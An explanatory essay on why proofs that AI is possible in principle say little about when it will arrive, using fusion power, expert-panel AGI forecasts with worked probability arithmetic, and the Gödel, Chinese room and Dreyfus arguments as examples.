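# Why arguments about what is possible in principle settle so little about AI timing and risk

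## What kinds of claim are made about what AI can do and when?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that people do with their minds, such as proving theorems, writing programs or holding a conversation. People disagree about what such machines could ever do, how soon they will do it, and whether the outcome will be safe. Many of these disputes start from what is possible "in principle". For example, a critic holds that no machine could ever think, and an opponent replies that nothing in physics prevents it. Because of the logic of these claims, the exchange has very little bearing on when a thinking machine will arrive, though the audience may come away believing otherwise.

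Most of the current argument concerns language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. They can use this skill to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters differ on exactly what counts as AGI, so a predicted date means little without the forecaster's definition.

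### Three kinds of claim

An impossibility claim is a claim that no machine, or no machine of a stated kind, can ever do a certain thing. In *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) examined several that people make about consciousness: that it requires an immaterial mind-stuff, that it can exist only in an organic brain, and that nothing manufactured could have it. A single machine of the stated kind that does the thing is enough to refute such a claim. A record of failures cannot prove it, because the claim also covers machines that nobody has yet built or imagined, although a long record may make it more believable. A proof would have to start from logic or the laws of nature and apply to every machine of that kind.

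An existence proof shows that something can be done by giving a case, natural or built, in which it has been done. Its form is "there is an x that does D". AI supplied one on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's language model, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that this conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers dates from 1859. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that, the next day, independent mathematicians announced that every step had passed several proof-checkers.

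A mathematician and a language model together settled a question that people had failed to answer for more than 160 years. This event is an existence proof, as distinct from the mathematical proof it produced. It refutes the claim that language models can contribute nothing at this level, but it doesn't show what share of such problems a model can solve, or how soon models will do comparable work in medicine or engineering.

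Rate claims concern quantities over time: how fast AI is advancing, when something will happen, or how often it happens. "There is an even chance of AGI by 2040" is a rate claim. If T is the year in which AGI first exists, the forecaster is asserting that P(T ≤ 2040) = 0.5, and a complete forecast is a curve, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), which can only stay level or rise as t grows. A sound proof that AGI is impossible would hold F at zero for every year. A proof that AGI is possible removes only the certainty that it will never come. It is compatible with a curve that reaches 0.9 by 2030, with one that has reached 0.01 by 2100, and with one that levels off far below 1 because people may never choose to build the thing. (How much such a proof should move a particular forecaster is a question of probability arithmetic.)

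Rate claims are also harder to test. If AGI arrived in 2039, that would neither confirm nor refute a forecast that gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. To judge the forecaster, one would have to check many of their forecasts and see whether the events they rated at 50% happened about half the time.

A single benchmark can support two of these arguments. The first correct answer to a hard task is an existence proof for that task, while scores collected over several years are data for a rate claim. Moving from the first to the second requires a bridging premise, an extra assumption that leads from "it can happen" to "it will happen" or "it will happen soon". Williams asks in an article's subtitle whether the Riemann result is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Answering yes requires assumptions about how skill at proofs carries over to other abilities and about what makes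 those abilities dangerous.

### What "possible" can mean

The word "cannot" is as ambiguous as any in the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten sentences that use it, each true for a different reason. For example, nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. You cannot get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. You cannot leave the palace, because the doors are locked.

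Four senses of "possible" matter most in arguments about technology, and each is narrower than the one before it. A thing is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, which is the standard definition in another entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It is physically possible if it is also consistent with the laws of nature. It is technically feasible if people have, or could soon have, the means to do it, and economically feasible if they could do it at a price somebody would pay. Showing that something is possible in one sense also shows that it is possible in the broader senses, but not in the narrower ones. For example, showing that a product is logically possible doesn't show that a company could sell it at a profit.

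In *Technology and Epistemic Possibility*, the philosopher Isaac Record treats a trip to the star Alpha Centauri by 2020 as physically possible but technologically and economically impossible. He also shows that technical feasibility depends on ideas as well as equipment. The historian Peter Galison argued that nothing could have replaced the early electronic computer ENIAC for certain calculations in the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. John Agar disagreed. He thought the decisive novelty was the Monte Carlo method, a technique of calculating with random numbers, which older ways of computing could have carried out. If Agar is right, a task can become feasible without any new machine.

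"Possible in principle" here means consistent with logic and the laws of nature, whatever the cost, method or date. "Feasible" means that people can achieve something with methods, money and time they have or could soon have. Only feasibility changes from year to year. Dennett remarked in 1994 that the film *Schindler's List* could in principle have been made entirely with computer animation, since each frame is only a grid of grey dots. He added that in practice no animator could do it, "but perhaps only for the time being".

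He also said that something may be possible in principle and still never happen. He wrote that nobody will ever synthesise a gall bladder from individual atoms, even though a gall bladder is just an assembly of atoms. He thought it unlikely that anyone would ever make a robot conscious in just the way people are, but the reason, he noted, might be deep or might be trivial, such as expense. Two people can therefore agree that something will never happen, even if one thinks it is impossible in principle and the other thinks it would be too expensive.

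### The ladder to the moon

Philosophers imagine a brain in a vat, whose nerves scientists stimulate so skilfully that it seems to itself to be living an ordinary life. They grant for the sake of argument that this is possible in principle. In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett replies, "One should be leery of these possibilities in principle." He adds that it is also possible in principle to build a stainless steel ladder to the moon, or to write out in alphabetical order every intelligible English conversation of less than a thousand words. David Ward quotes the passage at length in *Imaginary Scenarios, Black Boxes and Philosophical Method* (1995).

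Something can be called possible in principle even when it is physically out of reach. Suppose that only two words would make sense at each of 999 places in a conversation. That already allows 2^999 conversations, or roughly 10^300, while the observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms. The list of all conversations is logically possible, but there isn't enough matter to write it on. The ladder to the moon is little more feasible. A steel cable hanging near the Earth's surface would snap under its own weight at a few tens of kilometres, and the moon is some 380,000 kilometres away, at a distance that varies.

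A determined defender can always add stronger supports to the ladder, or engines along its rungs. Ward calls such an addition a "black box". His example is a man with 365 heads, which sounds absurd until the story is set in the year 3995, when a surgical team swaps one cloned head for another each morning. The surgery makes the story feel physically possible, although nobody has said how it works. "A sufficiently powerful computer" can serve the same purpose in an argument about AI if the speaker never says how powerful it is or what program it would run.

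Knowing that a ladder to the moon is possible in principle doesn't help anyone plan a journey there. It gives no cost or date and no reason to think that anyone will try, and when people did reach the moon they went by rocket. Possibility in principle can answer someone who says that a thing can never be done by any means. Dennett himself used it that way, arguing that nothing in principle prevents an artificial brain any more than an artificial heart, though the brain would be far more difficult to build and connect. Others argue that artificial general intelligence is possible by pointing to the human brain as an existence proof.

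### "Can" and "might"

A claim that something can happen is about the world, while a claim that it might happen is about what the speaker does not know. Philosophers usually call something "epistemically" possible for a person who does not know it to be false, a definition Record takes as a starting point. In this sense, my lost keys might be on the hook until I look and find it empty. After that, their being there is no longer epistemically possible for me, even though the hook can hold them.

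Something can also be possible as far as anyone knows but impossible in principle. Until November 2026, a careful mathematician could say that the Riemann hypothesis might be false. On the common view that mathematical truths hold necessarily, it never could have been false. "Might" referred to what mathematicians knew at the time, so the claim stopped being correct once the hypothesis was proved.

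The word "could" causes confusion in arguments about AI because it has two meanings. "AI could run a large company" may mean that existing systems have the ability, which a trial would test. It may also mean only that the speaker knows of nothing to prevent it, which can be true just because the speaker knows very little. Record therefore wants some uses of the word to carry a duty to check. He gives the example of someone who telephones the office to ask whether a letter has come. The caller won't be satisfied to hear that it is possible, and wants a colleague to go and look at the post.

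### A worked example: fusion power

Nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, shows how much the three kinds of claim can differ. Fusion indisputably releases energy, since it powers the stars. As a co-founder of the engineering firm Kyoto Fusioneering said in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away*, "the Sun is not running on venture capital". The Sun proves that fusion is possible, but the proof is rather narrow because the Sun holds its fuel together by its own weight, a method no engineer on Earth can copy.

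Laboratories have since added their own existence proofs. On 7 April 2025, the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.08 megajoules of laser energy at a small target and got back 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of 4.13 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). This shows that a machine can release more fusion energy than its lasers deliver to the target.

The 2025 shot produced about four times as much fusion energy as its lasers delivered, but far less than the electricity it consumed. The physicist John Holdren, formerly President Obama's science adviser, works through the numbers in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024). On an optimistic conversion, the shot's 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy would yield 5 megajoules of electricity, about an eightieth of what it used. By the same measure, the best run at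 the Joint European Torus, which confines its fuel with magnets, fell short of break-even by a factor of about 70. The 2025 shot therefore proves that fusion can release more energy than the lasers deliver, but not that it can produce net electricity.

Some of the obstacles between there and a power station are technical. Holdren says the facility fires two shots on a good day, while a laser power plant would need about ten a second, more than 400,000 times as many. Fuel pellets cost around $10,000 each when he last checked, and would have to cost a few cents. The other obstacles are economic. MIT News' *MIT researchers tackle the economic realities of fusion power* (2026) describes a framework that uses ten parameters, most of them from engineering and finance, to calculate an "economic Q", which is the money a plant earns divided by the money spent on it. Physicists have long used a similar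 ratio for energy. A plant with an economic Q below 1 could go out of business even if it worked flawlessly.

Informed people differ by decades on when fusion power will arrive. Bob Mumgaard, head of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, told a G20 meeting that fusion could be on the American grid in the early 2030s, and warned against "the fallacy that the past is prologue" (IANS, *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s*, 2026). The German academy acatech considers power plants unlikely before 2045 (*Nuclear fusion research*). Holdren would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. They all accept that fusion happens in stars and in laser experiments, but they disagree about materials, fuel supply, cost, and whether slow progress in the past is a guide to the next twenty years.

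Fusion companies' forecasts seem to have changed little after the laboratory results. In 2021, the year before the Californian lasers first achieved a positive energy gain, over two thirds of 35 companies surveyed expected fusion electricity on the grid in the 2030s. In 2026 the figure was 71% of 56 companies, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). The companies use such dates to raise money, and the group surveyed has changed, so the surveys are poor evidence of when fusion power will arrive. But the survey figures are consistent with the companies having assumed all along that the physics would work, in which case they would have learned little about timing from the demonstration.

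The American fusion company Helion is an example of how different kinds of claim can be confused. It had said that its prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate "net electricity", more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the stated goal had become "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires only that some fusion energy be turned into current. The new goal sounds similar but is a much easier existence proof. Two plasma physicists have also published arguments that a design like Helion's probably cannot work as intended. One argues that the fuel's ions would not stay hotter than its electrons, and Helion replies that it can recover the energy before the ions cool. If the critics are right, Helion's dates are no longer credible, but Mumgaard's are unaffected because Commonwealth is building a different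 kind of machine.

The example illustrates the logic and is no forecast for AI, which may move much faster than fusion or meet obstacles of its own. In either field, different evidence bears on each kind of claim:

| Kind of claim | What would prove it | What would refute it | What leaves it untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impossibility claim:** no machine of kind K can do D | An argument from logic or the laws of nature that covers every machine of the kind | One machine of the kind that does D | High cost, slow progress, or success by a machine of another kind |
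| **Existence proof:** D can be done, because this case did it | One case that survives checking | An error in the case, or a finding that it achieved something easier than D | Failures elsewhere, the price, and doubts about whether anyone will repeat it |
| **Rate claim:** D will happen by a certain date, at a certain pace or with a certain probability | Measurements over time, the arrival of D by the date, or, for probabilities, a good record over many forecasts | Measurements that show a different pace, a missed date, or a poor record over many forecasts | A demonstration that D is possible in principle, where nobody in the dispute had doubted it |

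## How far should a proof of possibility shift a forecast?

Every forecast that AGI will exist by a certain year combines a judgement about whether AGI is possible with a judgement about how soon it will come if it is. Probability theory separates the two. Let T again stand for the year in which AGI first exists, and read the upright bar as "given that":

P(T ≤ t) = P(possible) × P(T ≤ t | possible) + P(impossible) × P(T ≤ t | impossible)

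An impossible machine never arrives, so the second product is zero and the forecast reduces to

P(T ≤ t) = P(possible) × P(T ≤ t | possible)

"Possible" here means possible in principle. The conditional probability accounts for everything else: how hard the engineering is, what it costs, whether anyone pays for it and whether governments allow it.

Suppose a philosopher proves that AGI is possible but gives no hint of how to build it. P(possible) rises to 1, and the probability of AGI by a given year, conditional on its being possible, stays the same. The new forecast is therefore the old one divided by the old value of P(possible). A forecaster who had put P(possible) at 90% must multiply by about 1.11, which turns a 20% chance of AGI by some year into about 22%. One who had put it at 50% must double the forecast. The factor is the same for every year, so the proof raises the whole curve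 proportionally without moving its steepest part earlier.

### A panel of experts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed about once a month since June 2025. Across the first three surveys, 339 experts responded: 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The organisers wanted experts whom a government would be likely to consult, such as the most-cited AI researchers, staff of the leading companies and economists who study technology. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate probability forecasts on many subjects, and 1,400 members of the American public.

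Experts earn $2,000 for completing a full year of surveys. They can also win prizes under scoring rules that pay best, on average, when they state their honest probabilities. These prizes give little incentive for honesty on a question about 2100, because nobody can score the answers in time. A second weakness is that the experts who responded differed from those invited. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a prominent cause, compared with 14% of invitees. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to match the invitees and found that their main results hardly changed, though weighting can correct only for traits they had recorded.

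For most questions they report the median expert answer, the one in the middle when the answers are ranked. A few extreme answers cannot move the median far, and it has a good record as a way of combining forecasts.

The panel made its AGI forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, measured against human performance in 2025. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, and then the year in which this would happen if it does.

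The median expert put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%. Assuming agreement does come before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

### What certainty would add

Treat the 80% for the moment as if it were P(possible). The chance of AGI by 2039 is then 0.80 × 0.25, or 20%. If something convinced the experts that AGI was certain to arrive before 2100, and taught them nothing about when, the 0.80 would become 1 and the forecast for 2039 would rise to 25%. The same sum works for the later dates:

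| AGI by | Chance if it arrives before 2100 | Overall forecast | Forecast if arrival before 2100 were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 75% |

If the experts kept the 80% but moved their conditional median from 2050 to 2039, the forecast for 2039 would be 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. That eleven-year change adds 20 percentage points, while certainty of arrival this century adds five.

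Forecasts of AI timing can shift by more than a decade in a year. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. These researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the date for a separate question, about the full automation of labour, moved from 2164 to 2116. The two questions sound alike, but their answers differ by 69 years, so the wording of a question can affect a forecast more than a proof of possibility could.

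Different definitions also explain part of the gap between other forecasts. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, the median in July 2026 for the first "general AI system" was November 2030, two decades before the expert panel's date. The middle range was wide, from March 2028 to October 2036. Metaculus users are self-selected, and they were answering a question with different conditions from the panel's.

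The panel's forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040 rose between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Both times, members rated the effect on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of these experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

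These shifts are modest, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. The forecasts also concern AI's impact, which is only indirect evidence about when AGI will arrive. But AI already exists, so a forecast of its impact in 2040 has little to do with what is possible in principle. The panellists who changed their answers were revising their judgement of how fast AI will progress and what effect it will have. Their view of the danger also depends on speed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

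### Why even 25% is too high

A proof that AGI is possible would raise the forecast by less than the step from 20% to 25%, because the experts' missing 20% also includes the chance that AGI is possible but comes after 2100, and the chance that people could build it but never do. If only a quarter of the missing 20% is the chance that AGI is impossible, the probability that it is possible is already 95%, and a proof would raise the forecast for 2039 from 20% to about 21%.

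The panel's definition makes a proof of possibility even less relevant to the forecast, because it requires a product on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An argument that nothing in logic or physics forbids such a machine has no bearing on its price.

Multiplying two medians is also only an illustration. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%, and the chance of AGI by 2039, if it comes before 2100, at 25%, 10% and 60%. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the experts' overall forecasts for 2039 are 12.5%, 8% and 57%, with a median of 12.5%. The panel's true median could be above or below 20%, and finding it would require the individual answers.

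The panellists were predicting a verdict by the panel, which is not quite the same as predicting AGI. The pseudonymous blogger titotal works through the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, using an earlier question about whether progress by 2030 would be "rapid". A forecaster might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and think the panel would recognise it 90% of the time and wrongly announce it 20% of the time when progress had been slower. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or 36%. Panellists were actually asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid", which is even further from predicting rapid progress itself. The institute corrected its report after the criticism.

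The AGI question is simpler, and the distortion is smaller when the expert's underlying belief is strong. With the same error rates, an expert who gave AGI itself an 85% chance would give a positive verdict from the panel about an 80% chance.

### Proofs of impossibility

A sound proof that AGI is impossible would reduce P(possible) to zero, and with it a 20% forecast, whereas a proof that AGI is possible would raise that forecast by a few points at most. The difference shrinks when the forecaster has to allow for the chance that the impossibility proof is unsound.

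Suppose a forecaster who gives AGI by 2039 a 20% chance reads a claimed proof that AGI is impossible. Let c be the forecaster's confidence that the proof contains no mistake and covers every kind of machine that could count as AGI. If the proof holds, the chance of AGI by 2039 is zero. If it fails, the forecaster returns to 20%, because a bad argument for a conclusion does not make the conclusion false. The new forecast is therefore (1 − c) × 20%. At 5% confidence the forecast falls only to 19%, and at 50% it falls to 10%. To get below 1%, the forecaster must be more than 95% confident in the proof. Someone who had heard the argument before making the original forecast should move even less, having already allowed for it.

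A person who finds an impossibility argument interesting and cannot refute it can therefore still reasonably leave their forecast almost unchanged. Critics who call this evasion are assuming a much higher value of c than the forecaster does.

### Years without success

Another common argument appeals to the record: people have tried to build thinking machines since the 1950s, and AGI has not arrived. This is evidence against possibility, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives its strength. Suppose a forecaster began with P(possible) = 0.9 and thought that, if AGI were possible, there was still a 0.7 chance of no success by now. If AGI were impossible, failure was certain. The revised probability is

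P(possible | no success so far) = (0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.63 / 0.73 ≈ 0.86

Decades of failure have lowered the probability that AGI is possible by four percentage points. The size of the drop depends on how surprising the failure is. A forecaster who had been confident of success by now, and gave failure only a 0.2 chance if AGI were possible, would have to lower the probability that AGI is possible from 0.9 to 0.64.

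Failure so far is also evidence against fast progress. Suppose we split the 0.9 equally between a "fast" world, in which the chance of no success so far was 0.5, and a "slow" world, in which it was 0.9. The average is still 0.7. After the years of failure, the probability of the fast world falls from 45% to 31%, that of the slow world rises from 45% to 55%, and that of impossibility rises from 10% to 14%. Most of the probability lost by the fast world goes to the slow world, so a long wait mainly supports the view that AGI is harder than people had hoped, and only slightly supports the view that nobody can build it.

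The wait's implications for the next few years are less clear. A 2011 forum post, *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, asked whether at some point each further year without a takeoff should start to lower one's estimate for the following decade. A reply pointed to a puzzle studied in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994). As a search continues without result, the chance of ever succeeding falls, yet the chance of succeeding on the next try can rise.

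Suppose there is a 90% chance that a key is in one of ten boxes, each equally likely, and a 10% chance that it is in none. Each box then has a 9% chance of holding it. If the first five boxes are empty, the chance that the key is in any box falls from 90% to 82%, but the chance that it is in the next one rises from 9% to 16%.

The effect depends on the number of boxes being limited. Suppose instead that AGI, if possible, has a constant 5% chance of arriving in any year, however long people have tried. With P(possible) at 0.9, the chance for the first year is 4.5%, and after 20 years of failure the chance for the next year is 3.8%. The answer to the forum's question depends on whether researchers are working through a finite list of obstacles or making repeated attempts that bring them no closer. We can't distinguish these cases by the number of years alone, but we can by partial successes,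 because each one suggests that a box is now open.

### When a demonstration should move a forecast a long way

The factor 1/P(possible) is small only for people who already thought AGI was probably possible. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance that AGI was possible, and a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039 if so, started with a forecast of 1.25%. A convincing proof that AGI is possible multiplies that forecast by 20, raising it to 25%, the same as the forecast of someone who had the same view of the engineering and never doubted that AGI was possible.

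Besides proving that something is possible, a demonstration can show how it was done and what it cost. Suppose a laboratory built a system that met every part of the panel's definition except the price, and that cost 50 times as much as human labour. Its price would have to fall tenfold to meet the definition. That would take a little over three years if the cost halved every year, and almost 17 if it halved every five years. The rate of decline is a bridging premise, but forecasters can measure it. A proof that a suitable program exists, without a way to find it, would give them nothing to measure.

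The same decomposition shows how much such evidence can matter. Suppose the experts' 25% for 2039 combines a 30% chance of a fast world, where AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by then, with a 70% chance of a slow world, where it has a 10% chance. They then see a demonstration that was four times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one. The probability of the fast world rises from 30% to 63%, and the conditional chance of AGI by 2039 rises from 25% to 42%. With the 0.80 unchanged, the overall forecast rises from 20% to 33%, whereas certainty that AGI will eventually arrive would raise it only to 25%.

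Mathematics has supplied a real case. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, only one of which people had solved by then. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who has sat on the panel since August 2025, reviews such forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He reports that over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. His own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He dates AI's solution of one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, to September 2026.

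Most of these forecasters had expected the feat to come later and had not called it impossible, so what they learned was that progress was faster than they had expected. Other measurements also showed this. The panel's median expert had expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might occupy a doctoral student for days. Todd puts the score at 94% by September 2026. Anyone whose AGI date depended on slow progress in mathematics has good reason to predict an earlier one.

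How far to bring the forecast forward depends on whether progress in mathematics predicts progress in the other occupations in the panel's definition. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on national output or employment by late 2026, and that they were right. A demonstration in mathematics may be four times as likely when AGI is near as when it is not, or hardly more likely if proofs turn out to suit machines unusually well because machines can check their own work at every step.

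## Is human-level AI possible in principle, and who denies it?

Forecasters who give AGI a high P(possible) usually have the human brain in mind. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a physical system that obeys the laws of nature.
2. People have general intelligence because of what their brains do.
3. So at least one kind of physical system can produce general intelligence.

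This is an existence proof that uses a natural case. Someone who thinks that reasoning requires an immaterial soul will reject the second premise. Anyone who accepts both premises must accept that the laws of nature allow general intelligence. But we need further premises to conclude that a machine we build can have it, and most of the well-known denials are objections to one of those.

### From a brain to a machine

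A brain is made of living cells, so one extra premise is that another material could do the same work. *Why no AGI?* (2015), a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, treats this as the natural assumption. The premise is reasonable, since a pump can replace a heart, but we can't tell from a single example of general intelligence which of its features matter.

Another premise is that a computer can do what a brain does. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, the idealised computer Alan Turing described in 1936, can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following fixed rules. The thesis does not cover whatever a brain does besides following rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed the stronger Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal quantum computer, one that calculates using quantum effects, can perfectly simulate any finite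 physical system. If the principle is true and the brain is such a system, some program would reproduce everything the brain does.

Deutsch concludes in a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School website that AGI "must be possible", given enough time and memory. In a passage quoted in the forum post *link david deutsch on why we dont have agi yet*, he says he proved the principle in the 1980s. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, call the principle a conjecture. Such a proof has to start from a theory of physics, here quantum theory, and can be no more certain than that theory.

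The last premise is that people can find the right arrangement of parts and build it. This doesn't follow from physics alone. As a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten noted, a materialist can believe that a suitable device would do whatever a person does without believing that anyone will ever be able to make one.

Different routes to AGI depend on different premises. Engineers who grew a thinking machine from living neurons would not need intelligence to be possible in other materials, and a machine that wasn't a digital computer would not need the brain to be computable. A computer that matched people at cognitive work by its own methods would not need to simulate a brain. An argument against one premise therefore rules out only the routes that depend on it.

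Deutsch's essay also shows that the argument does little to settle when AGI will arrive. He was certain that AGI was possible, but wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He thought that people who believed AGI was impossible and people who believed it was imminent were both wrong. He blamed the delay on bad philosophy. He thought one idea might be enough to end it, though the idea would have to be among the best anyone had ever had, and he gave no year for its arrival.

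### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known mathematical objection is to the premise about computers. A formal system is a set of axioms, or starting assumptions, with fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. *Infinities, impossibilities, and the man in the white linen suit* (Harper, 2026) describes David Hilbert's hope that every mathematical truth would follow mechanically from such a system. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that this was impossible. He showed how to construct, for any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, a sentence G equivalent to "there is no proof of G in this system". If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, and so would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which means that G is true.

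The philosopher J. R. Lucas applied Gödel's incompleteness theorem to minds in 1961. A computer follows fixed rules, so what it can prove corresponds to some formal system, and that system has a sentence G that the computer cannot prove. A human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. Lucas inferred that no computer is equivalent to the mathematician's mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and concluded that the brain must exploit some physical process that no computer can simulate. Deutsch writes in the Oxford Martin School essay that he and most researchers in quantum computation don't think unknown physics is a plausible source of the brain's abilities.

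The weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a computer can prove that conditional statement too. To go further, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent, and nobody has a way of knowing that for a system complicated enough to match a human mind.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that Lucas also assumes a real program behaves like an ideal reasoner that instantly knows every consequence of its axioms. People can reason despite holding contradictory beliefs, and a program can be built to guess, make mistakes and correct them as people do.

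Even if the argument were sound, it would have little bearing on useful work, because it concerns one specially constructed sentence for each machine. AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not count against the argument, because Lucas never said that machines would fail at proofs inside a formal system. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the whole proof lies inside such a system.

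The computer scientist William Rapaport says that showing no computer can perform some mental task requires a logical or mathematical proof, like Turing's proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, observes that no such argument about thinking has won general acceptance. He concludes only that there is no known logical reason to think AI will fail, which is a weaker claim than that it will succeed.

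### Searle and understanding

In his 1980 Chinese room argument, John Searle granted that a computer could do everything a person can do, yet the argument is often listed among the proofs that AI is impossible. He imagined a program that converses in Chinese as well as a native speaker. Searle, who knew no Chinese, sits in a room with the program written out as instructions on paper, and follows them to answer the Chinese symbols he receives. The people outside get perfect answers, but Searle understands none of them, and nobody else is in the room. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

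Many philosophers reject that conclusion, some because they think the whole arrangement understands, rather than the man inside it. This dispute doesn't matter for forecasting, because the expert panel's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform professionals at a limited cost, not to understand anything. Searle's room would meet that definition if it were quick and cheap enough.

Armstrong and colleagues derive a prediction from the intuition behind Searle's Chinese room. If understanding needs something brain-like, and if behaving intelligently is harder without understanding, then a team that builds with brain-like parts should beat a team that writes ordinary programs. The prediction depends entirely on the second premise, which Searle's argument doesn't contain.

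### Dreyfus: right about the 1960s

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, attacked the methods AI researchers were using. He thought people rely on skills they can't put into rules. They recognise a face without listing its features, and they use the situation to work out what an ambiguous sentence means. He later stressed that such skills come from having a body and living among other people. Digital computers of the time followed explicit rules written by programmers, so he expected them to fail wherever people depended on skill and context.

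In 1955, four researchers proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College based on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues note that the four were the leading experts of their day and had planned carefully, and that the IBM 701, which one of them had designed, had about nine kilobytes of memory. The researchers went from a claim about what is possible in principle to an expectation about one summer, and that expectation was wrong by decades.

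Dreyfus had no background in AI when he published *Alchemy and AI* in 1965. He predicted that optimism about the field would fade, that good chess programs were a long way off, and that the methods then in use would fail to handle ambiguity in language. Armstrong and colleagues judge that he was right on these points and, more unusually, for the right reasons. They add that people in 1965 had good grounds for ignoring him, because outsiders who contradict a field's experts are usually wrong.

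Dreyfus went wrong when he treated these criticisms as a limit on digital computers. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" for them, and that in the long run people should think about "non-digital automata". Digital computers went on to beat every human at chess and to translate between languages, mostly because researchers found methods he hadn't considered. Modern systems are neural networks, which are large collections of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, so programmers don't have to write the rules that Dreyfus thought were impossible to write.

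Dreyfus later said that he had never claimed AI was impossible. Armstrong and colleagues give this little weight because the 1965 paper strongly suggests a limit on progress, though even that paper left room for machines other than digital computers. His evidence supported the claims that progress would be slow and that the methods of the day would not be enough. Both could be true whether or not a digital computer could ever match a person, so his accuracy about the 1960s was no reason to trust him about the limit.

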